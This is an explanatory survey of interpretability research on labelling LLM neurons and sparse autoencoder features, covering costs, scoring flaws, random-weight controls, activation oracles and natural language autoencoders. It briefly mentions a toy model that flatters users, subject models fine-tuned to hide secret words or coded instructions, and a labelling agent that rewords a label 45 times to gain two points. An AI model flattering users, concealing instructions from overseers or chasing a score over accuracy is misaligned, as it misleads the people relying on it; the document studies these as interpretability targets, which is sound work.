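Andrylie and colleagues kept their costs low by choosing features before labelling them. Their autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B had about two million features. Labelling and scoring them all at the same rates would have cost roughly $190,000. They ran the model on text in 15 languages and counted how often each feature fired in each language, which requires no explainer or scorer. They then kept the features that fired often in one language and less than half as often in each of the others.

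### Rare features and small explainers

Recording activations takes little computation per token, but collecting examples of rare features takes a lot of text. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations over 10 million tokens for an autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. On average, 30% of the features fired no more than 200 times and 15% never fired. In an autoencoder with 16,000 features, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times. When the text was closer to the larger autoencoder's training data, only 1% of its features never fired.

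A smaller explainer can cost more than a larger one if it makes many attempts at each neuron. A model with 8 billion parameters does about a ninth as much computation per token as one with 70 billion. The trained explainer that Choi and colleagues compared with a human expert had 25 attempts at each neuron. Twenty-five attempts by the smaller model take nearly three times as much computation as one attempt by the larger model, and they produce 25 candidates to score.

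SAEVerbalizer labels a feature from its direction instead of from example passages. This saves more on each label, but training it required 48,000 existing labels. Having agents write that many at the prices above would cost between $19,000 and $82,000. That is far less than having agents label a million features, though a model trained on agents' labels might write worse labels than the agents do.

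### One model, two bills

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in total. Labelling their positive and negative activations separately would take about 918,000 labels. Autoencoders with 262,144 features at each layer would take 8.4 million.

The estimates below use the Llama token price given above and assume that A100 processors cost $4 an hour and run at a third of their peak speed. They also assume that each autoencoder trains on a billion tokens, that recording covers 10 million tokens, and that every label is tested with both detection and fuzzing.

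| | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Training autoencoders | about $5,000 | none |
| Recording activations | about $10 | about $2 |
| Writing labels | $3,600 | $400 |
| Scoring labels | $106,000 | $11,600 |

Training would probably cost more in practice, because researchers often train several autoencoders to find good settings. With agents, labelling the features would cost $3.3 million to $14 million, compared with $360,000 to $1.6 million for the neurons. But the neurons are better value only if their labels are about as informative as the features' labels.

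### What features add

For years the evidence favoured features over neurons. When Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, the gap narrowed, but neurons still scored well below features.

Features can also represent specific things that no single neuron does. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested this with 1,500 two-word phrases. They compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from the layer's input, using a few features at a time. For each phrase, they picked the unit that best detected it, then checked whether the phrase appeared where that unit activated most strongly. It did for 75.6% of phrases with transcoder features, and for almost none with neurons. In a Gemma 4 model with many more neurons, the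 figure for neurons was 20.1%.

### Splitting, absorption and error

A dictionary of features has no single correct size. In larger dictionaries, broad features tend to split into narrower ones, so a feature for dogs might become separate features for breeds, puppies and dog food. Each of these needs its own label, and a researcher who wants to suppress the whole topic has to find them all.

Features can also absorb one another. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with S, with direction $d_S$, and another represents the word "snake", with direction $d_{\text{snake}}$. Rewriting the activation for "snake" then takes two active features. Training penalises active features, so the autoencoder can do better by learning one direction for the word:

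$$d'_{\text{snake}} = d_{\text{snake}} + d_S$$

The reconstruction is equally good with one active feature instead of two, and the S feature no longer fires on "snake". The label "words that begin with S" still fits every passage where the feature fires, but it fails on exceptions such as "snake", which a test with random passages will rarely include.

Arora and colleagues cite splitting, absorption and the error term as drawbacks of learned features. The error term is the part of an activation that the features don't reproduce. It has no label, so if a behaviour partly depends on it, even perfect labels for every feature leave part of the behaviour unexplained.

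As dictionaries grow, their features may also depend less on the subject model and more on the random starting point of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders trained from different starting points. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in another run. With a million features, only 22,000 did. The cost of labelling grows about 30-fold, while the number of features that reappear little more than doubles. Many of the others still represent recognisable concepts, but a label for one of them may be useless for the next transcoder trained on the same model.

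### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" instead of "has", and measured the difference $m$ between the model's scores for the two verbs. They estimated each neuron's effect on $m$, kept the neurons with the largest effects, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit $C$ is

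$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit under study fixed. If $m$ is 5 in the intact model, 0 with everything fixed and 4.8 with only the circuit active, the faithfulness is 0.96. They also did the reverse, fixing only the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect result on both tests. Earlier comparisons favoured features partly because they used the output of a layer of neurons, where the neurons' contributions are mixed. Measuring the neurons directly made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. This method replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations and needs one backward pass, compared with ten for the older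 method.

Subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and even a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody can interpret. But Arora and colleagues also studied questions where the model must work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

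### Does a neuron have one job?

Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron-labelling project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

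On this view, a neuron learns one pattern and then related ones, so superposition is mostly the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also interprets a famous image neuron, which responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, as a detector of V shapes.

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. The 2023 project had found only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't comparable like for like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that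 about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The standard for calling a neuron interpretable still differs between the two GPT-2 XL results.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so neurons affect the model's predictions mainly when they fire strongly. Agents then labelled the neurons, and a judge given a label predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, so even labels that are too broad could score well. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its label, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. Tigges and colleagues accept that some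 neurons really are polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the model's activations, so it can fire on very different texts and still do the same thing. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic label, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

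In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen with the help of labels steered models about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search.

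### Where the two approaches meet

Many learned features closely match single neurons, which removes part of the disagreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for transcoder features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In the later layers of the smallest Gemma model they compared, these features made up 5.9% of the dictionary but 57.9% of all feature activations. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37.1% and 82.8%. These features were much rarer in early layers.

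The transcoder's version of a neuron typically fires about a third as often as the neuron itself, which may help explain why features get better scores. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons about as easy to interpret as features when they tested only the strongest activations, but noticeably harder when they sampled from the whole range.

Weaker activations matter more for some purposes than for others. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons on each token and trained a small linear correction to the layer's output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder learns therefore improves the reconstruction but has little effect on behaviour. Features did better than neurons on another test, which measures how much of an output a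 small set of units can account for, but only with one of the two types of transcoder they compared.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports that he also objects that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron might play a different role in combination with others. This objection applies equally to learned features, which also act in combination.

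testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the Goodfire work but notes that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. The post also points out that interpretability is supposed to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody has tested. Labels based on ordinary text may fail there.

For a narrow concept such as a particular phrase, the evidence still favours learned features. For a first map of a whole model, neurons look like the better choice, particularly in later layers, provided the labels describe what strong activations add to the output. Some researchers now put less weight on complete maps of either kind. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted away from its long-term effort to break whole models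 down into interpretable components, and now concentrates on nearer-term safety work, including investigating why a model misbehaved.

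## What labels leave out or get wrong

A label implies a prediction for every text the model could read, but the usual tests check it on about a hundred passages, half of them chosen because the unit fires there. A label can predict well on those passages and still be wrong about most other text.

### False alarms that a balanced test hides

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al.) tested the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence around each one. On average, the neuron fired on only 64% of these words or phrases. In a large body of text, the label covered only half of the passages on which the neuron fired. Labels paired with random neurons got nothing right, so the real labels do carry information. But among these high-scoring labels,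 a higher simulation score did not mean a more accurate label (the correlation was −0.1).

One neuron, labelled as responding to colour words, fired in a sentence about shades of violet and pink but not in one about shades of magenta. Another, whose label mentioned the word "most", fired on "most people" but not on "most talented artist".

A simulation score can miss a label that is too broad. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten excerpts, the five that activated the neuron most strongly and five random ones. The test can reveal the mistake only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance of including one is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%. The label would nearly always get a perfect score, although half of what it predicts is wrong.

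Detection has the same weakness. Suppose a feature fires on one passage in a thousand. A scorer that reads the label correctly flags 95% of the activating passages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 95% of the time. But 100,000 passages of ordinary text contain only 100 that activate the feature. The scorer flags 95 of those and 4,995 others, so when it predicts that the feature fires, it is right in

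$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

of cases. To be right half the time, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand.

A small balanced test can't measure a very low false-alarm rate. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical test, with 50 activating passages and 50 random ones per feature. If the scorer had a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about 9% of its positive predictions on ordinary text would be right, yet about 60% of such tests would show no false alarms. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity checks on the metrics themselves and traced failures on two of the checks to some metrics' poor handling of imbalanced data. The argument is mathematical, so it applies to images as well as text.

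A label gives a false alarm when it fits a passage but the feature doesn't fire there. False alarms matter when someone uses the label to predict where else the feature will fire, but not when they use it to understand a passage where the feature has already fired.

Labels can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could cover all Italian food or just the ingredients of a pizza. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations. This would remove the ambiguity but make labels much harder to read.

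### Finding the neurons that matter

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels pick out neurons that the model uses. Suppose some neurons are labelled as representing years. The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the researchers replace those neurons' activations with the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now answer 2001.

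Researchers tested GPT-4's neuron labels for numbers, verbs, time expressions and places. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how strongly the labels tied them to it, then swapped the activations of a growing share of the neurons, starting with the highest-ranked. Choosing neurons by label worked better than choosing them at random for numbers, but not for most tasks.

A simpler ranking, based on how closely each neuron's activations followed the concept's words in the test inputs, did far better than the labels. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this ranking accounted for 80% of the effect. So the right neurons existed, but using the labels had missed them. The groups that mattered still contained hundreds of neurons, and the researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer.

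These labels date from 2023 and describe a 2019 model, and later results are better. Shone and Dunlap steered newer models about as well using neurons chosen by their labels as using trained methods.

### What strong examples leave out

In a 2026 test on Gemma 2 2B, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature's strongest activations often look clean and suggest one pattern. The weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier, so a label can be accurate for the top 2% but uninformative about the rest.

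Activating passages also can't show where a feature fails to fire. A feature that fires only on harmful requests may still miss most of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without labels, so that a bad label couldn't distort the result. They showed 15 short passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

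One study started with 10,000 features from an autoencoder with a million features and kept 2,061. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Because the new texts might have been poor imitations, people compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it. They rated 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real passages, compared with 83% for passages that did activate the feature.

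Tian and colleagues found that about 6% of interpretable features have poor sensitivity, if "poor" means firing on half the texts or fewer. Parkhamchuk and Payne instead cite the study as finding that most do. The true share may well be higher than 6%, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that stopped firing when their examples were cut short. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger autoencoders, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million.

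Low sensitivity limits what an experiment on a feature can show. If a "harmful requests" feature fires on half of all harmful requests, a researcher who switches it off learns only how the model handles that half.

### Four ways for a label to fit

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, argue that no single score captures how well a label fits, and use four.

The clarity score compares the unit's activations on texts that a model wrote from the label with its activations on ordinary passages. The responsiveness score uses only ordinary passages, which a model has rated for whether they express the labelled concept. Both scores are $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the chance that a random text with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random text without it. A score of 0.78 means that the text with the concept produces the stronger activation in 89% of pairs.

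Purity measures how far passages with the concept fill the top of the list when the rated passages are ranked by activation. It is low if the unit also fires strongly on unrelated things.

Faithfulness comes from steering. The subject model continues random texts while the researchers multiply the unit's activation by various factors, and a judge records the share of continuations that express the concept. If $R_0$ is that share with the unit switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any setting, the score is

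$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 2% of continuations with the unit off and 19% at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.17.

A label can score high on some of the four measures and low on others. One feature fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature mention belts. Clarity is low because a model asked to write about belts seldom uses the idiom.

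Each score in the table is an average over about a thousand units from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the labels come from Neuronpedia and the rest from Puri and colleagues.

| Units | Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
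| 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Better prompts and a better explainer raised the labels' scores for clarity, responsiveness and purity but barely changed faithfulness, which stayed below 0.2 in nearly every comparison. Labels written from the tokens that a feature promotes scored somewhat higher on faithfulness (0.29, against 0.21 for the ordinary labels in the same comparison) but lower on clarity.

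Neurons scored only 0.01, but the comparison with features was unfair. The researchers multiplied each neuron's current activation, which may be close to zero on a random text, whereas they set features to multiples of the highest activation they had seen. The measure also doesn't count suppressing a concept as a success.

Puri and colleagues also examined the labels for Llama 3.1 8B neurons written by an explainer model that Choi and colleagues had trained. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top 10% by simulation score were only marginally better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. Training on high-scoring labels seems to have taught the explainer to leave out a neuron's other meanings.

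### When a unit fires and what it does

A unit reads one thing and writes another. An autoencoder feature has a direction $e$ that determines when it fires and a direction $d$ that it adds to the activations when it does. Labels written from activating passages describe only the reading half. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine both halves directly from the weights, without any text or explainer. For the writing half, they normalise $d$ and then find the tokens it promotes in the same way as VocabProj. For the reading half, they compute

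$$\text{input scores} = W_E\, e$$

where $W_E$ is the matrix that turns tokens into activations at the start of the model. High input scores mark the tokens that switch the feature on.

Liu and Deng count a feature as semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, with similar spellings, similar embeddings and a few tokens that stand out. One such feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Averaged over layers, about 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B had coherent output tokens. These percentages depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass each of the three tests. The pattern across layers barely changed when they moved the cut-offs, so it is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any early features have coherent output tokens, but many have coherent input tokens. By the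 last layer, more than half have coherent output tokens and almost none have coherent input tokens. A label based on activating text may therefore suit early features but fail to capture what late ones do.

To check that the weights predict real effects, Liu and Deng switched off semantic features on the texts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a non-semantic feature of similar size did.

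Some of the remaining features may represent ideas that no short list of tokens captures, and some help to direct attention. An attention head computes a query and a key at each token, then copies information to each token from those whose keys best match its query. By adding its direction at a token, a feature can change the query, which affects where that token gets information, or the key, which affects whether later tokens get information from it. Liu and Deng picked out features whose weights suggested a strong effect on queries or keys. For queries, switching off one of these features typically changed the relevant attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as switching off a matched feature did. For keys, the change was typically 9 to 37 times as large.

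Those ratios show that a feature can have a measurable function that no description of its activating text would mention. But the features were chosen for their strong predicted effect, so the ratios don't measure how much of the model's behaviour depends on them.

### Scores that favour simple labels

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma features by hand, and 19 failed. Seven were too narrow or too broad. Another seven described the input when the feature was about what comes next. Two were wrong, including "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", and three were unclear or far too long. One label used 89 words to list days and times, while the researchers described the feature in 14 words as temporal information in announcements of formal events.

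They then built an agent to fix these faults. It could write test sentences, look at weaker activations, steer the model and revise its label. They also asked interpretability experts to label features by hand with similar tools. The table gives average scores on the 27 features that all three labelled.

| | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
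| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit how good labels can be. If many features have no clean meaning, no label can describe them well. They point out that the best score from any method fell from 92% for features that fire mostly on one token to 77% for features that fire across many.

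A ceiling could explain why the agent did no better than Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse on the same features. The experts' labels covered unusual cases and described effects on the output, and the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have had trouble applying them. Delphi's label for one feature was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. For another feature, the expert wrote that it anticipates a word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input. A third expert label scored well below chance even though it held up in manual tests.

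The embedding scores support the same conclusion. The experts were less than two points behind on that test, which doesn't require a language model to apply the label as a rule. In Paulo and colleagues' earlier comparison, a person's labels scored about as well as Claude's, so people can write labels that do well on these tests.

Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the experts' labels by their own criteria, so the labels may still have been worse than they believe. Features spread over many tokens are also probably harder to describe. But the experts' lower scores seem to come mostly from a fault in the scoring. Giving the same labels to people, or to a stronger scorer, would test this directly by showing whether the gap closes.

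The scores also shaped the agent's behaviour. It had a steering tool for the features that Delphi mislabels, but rarely used it because knowing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise the score. On one feature, the agent tested four theories and then reworded the label 45 times to gain two percentage points. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi.

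Small differences between scores may mean nothing at all. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features:

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within a feature}}}$$

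A value near 1 means that a feature keeps its score when the procedure changes. When the activating passages were randomly redrawn from the same text collection, the value was about zero for simulation and at most 0.18 for detection. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores barely changed between draws, so this instability was not visible in them.

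Rewording the labels made little difference to simulation or detection, where the value stayed above 0.8, but for fuzzing it was only about 0.25. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. The studies used different models, which may explain the difference. A score can also follow human judgement across a wide range of labels yet be too noisy to rank similar ones. Either way, choosing the "most interpretable" features from a single run is partly random.

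### Labels for an untrained network

A high score could also reflect structure in the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) by training autoencoders on untrained networks.

They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the model before training. Two others replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings. They then trained an autoencoder on each version in the normal way, labelled 100 features per autoencoder and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. This is a harder control than the one Paulo and colleagues ran, which used a random autoencoder on a trained model.

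For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In a separate control, where every occurrence of a token got a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore require some consistent structure in the activations, but that structure can come from the text rather than from training. Even a random network produces similar activations each time it processes the word "Tuesday", so an autoencoder can find a direction for them, and the label "the word 'Tuesday'" would be correct.

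Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they looked at how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. They measured the spread as

$$-\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that fires on one token scores 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens scores about 2.1. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, only that average label scores can't show that they do.

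Earlier experiments had different results. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Model size explains part of the difference in results, since Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes they tested. They suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, unlike the meanings of words, aren't necessarily rare in the data.

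One reply to the random-network control is to add a test that random networks fail. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also reports high detection scores for a randomly initialised GPT-2, but the features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from another random seed. Stability across seeds is therefore a useful second check. It is also a strict one, because most features in Shabalin and Piotrowski's largest dictionaries didn't reappear either, even though those dictionaries came from a trained model.

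*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's raw dimensions for concepts, without an autoencoder. Its average score for Qwen 3.5-4B was 0.80 with trained weights and 0.61 with random ones. With random weights, none of 175 concepts reached the threshold of 0.75 in Qwen or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. Each random model came from a single seed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the problem lies with autoencoder features and their scores, and that other methods can pass the random-weight control.

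Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. The restriction still left the features a lot of room to learn, which makes the similar scores less worrying. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and also a cosine of 0.6 with some meaningful direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in that model typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers instead used fixed random directions to determine when features fire, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7.

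Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general, which seems right. A good score is evidence that a label fits a feature. To show that training produced the feature, a researcher also has to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model and find nothing comparable.

### Correct labels without the connections

Even if every unit had a complete and correct label, the labels would not explain why the model flatters its users.

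Take a model with three units. One fires when the user states an opinion ($O = 1$), one fires when the opinion is false ($F = 1$), and the third fires when the model is about to agree. The third unit fires if

$$w_O\, O + w_F\, F > 0$$

With $w_O = 1$ and $w_F = -2$, the model agrees with true opinions and not with false ones. With $w_O = 1$ and $w_F = 0$, it agrees with both. All three labels are correct and are the same in both models. The flattery comes from $w_F$, the weight on a connection between two units, and neither unit's label includes it.

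Real connections are harder to read. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work with transcoders, where the direct contribution of an earlier feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is

$$f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The strength $f_i$ depends on the text, while the weights fix the product in brackets. If $f_i$ is 4 and the product is 0.5, feature $i$ adds 2 to the input of feature $j$. But many of these products are noise in practice, because the two features don't fire together or other contributions cancel the effect. Golimblevskaia and colleagues keep only the products that are extreme outliers, then run the model to check that the tokens identified from them activate the feature.

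Other tokens also contribute to a feature's activation through attention heads, and these contributions depend on context. One feature in Gemma 2 2B fires on references to things the text has already mentioned. The word it fires on may be different every time, so a list of activating words shows no pattern. Golimblevskaia and colleagues first trace which earlier tokens contributed through attention, then show the explainer only those tokens and the word the feature fired on, which produces a better label.

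Researchers label individual units, but there are too many connections between units to label each one. Two layers with 16,384 features each have 268 million possible pairs between them, before counting attention. Researchers can instead look for the circuit behind one behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did with subject-verb agreement. They can then use labels to guess what each unit in the circuit contributes and decide which experiment to run next.

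## Models trained to describe activations in free text

A unit's label is the same for every input, but the subject model's activations change with every token. To find out what the model represents at one point in a conversation, a researcher with a labelled sparse autoencoder has to look up the active features, perhaps 15 of them, and work out what they mean together. Some newer methods skip this step by training a language model to describe the whole activation in a sentence or a paragraph.

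Language models can take activations as input because an activation is a list of numbers, like the embedding that represents each token when it enters the model. A researcher can put a placeholder token in a prompt, replace its embedding with an activation from the subject model, and ask what the placeholder means. Models that haven't been trained for this task sometimes answer sensibly, but training helps a lot. SAEVerbalizer works similarly, but it reads the fixed direction of a single feature instead of everything active at one token.

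### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) take an activation from the subject model, scale it to the length of the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, and add it to that activation. The rest of the prompt is a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

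Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Some came from conversations in which a hidden instruction told the model how to behave, such as talking like a pirate. Others came from seven classification datasets. A third kind needed no human labels because the oracle only had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in ordinary text. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

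Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. In one game, the subject model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, where the subject model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. None of the oracles had been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

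An oracle's weakness is that the question itself suggests an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about memorable brand names. In a multiple-choice test described in the post *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an oracle read the tokens just before the subject model answered A or B. Its predictions of the answer scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

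### Does a model explain itself best?

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is unusually good at reading its own activations. They fine-tuned several models, including a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, to explain Llama 3.1 8B. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, predict how the output would change if an activation were swapped for one from another text, and predict whether removing part of the prompt would change the answer. The correct answers for these tasks came from existing interpretability methods.

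The table gives results for the first task, where the maximum score is 100. The first column of scores measures agreement with existing labels for features the explainer had not seen. The other two columns give simulation scores for whole activations and for differences between pairs of activations, both of which are unlike the training data.

| Explainer | Features | Whole activations | Differences |
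|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject model) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations aligned first | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

The subject model, Llama 3.1 8B, did better than a 70-billion-parameter model, and the gap was largest on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues found a similar advantage in the other two tasks. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, explained Llama 3.1 8B just as well as Llama 3.1 8B explained itself. The 70-billion-parameter model also improved a lot after the researchers trained a translation between its activations and the subject's. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, without anything like self-knowledge being needed to explain it. A copy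 of the subject model is still a good starting point for an explainer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Oracles and self-explaining models can only learn from questions that researchers know how to answer. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) avoids this limit by scoring each description on whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026. Slava Chalnev had independently developed a very similar method.

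An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description. It keeps just the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and a final linear step converts its last activation into an estimate of $h$. Training minimises the average squared distance between the estimate and the original:

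$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\Big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\Big]$$

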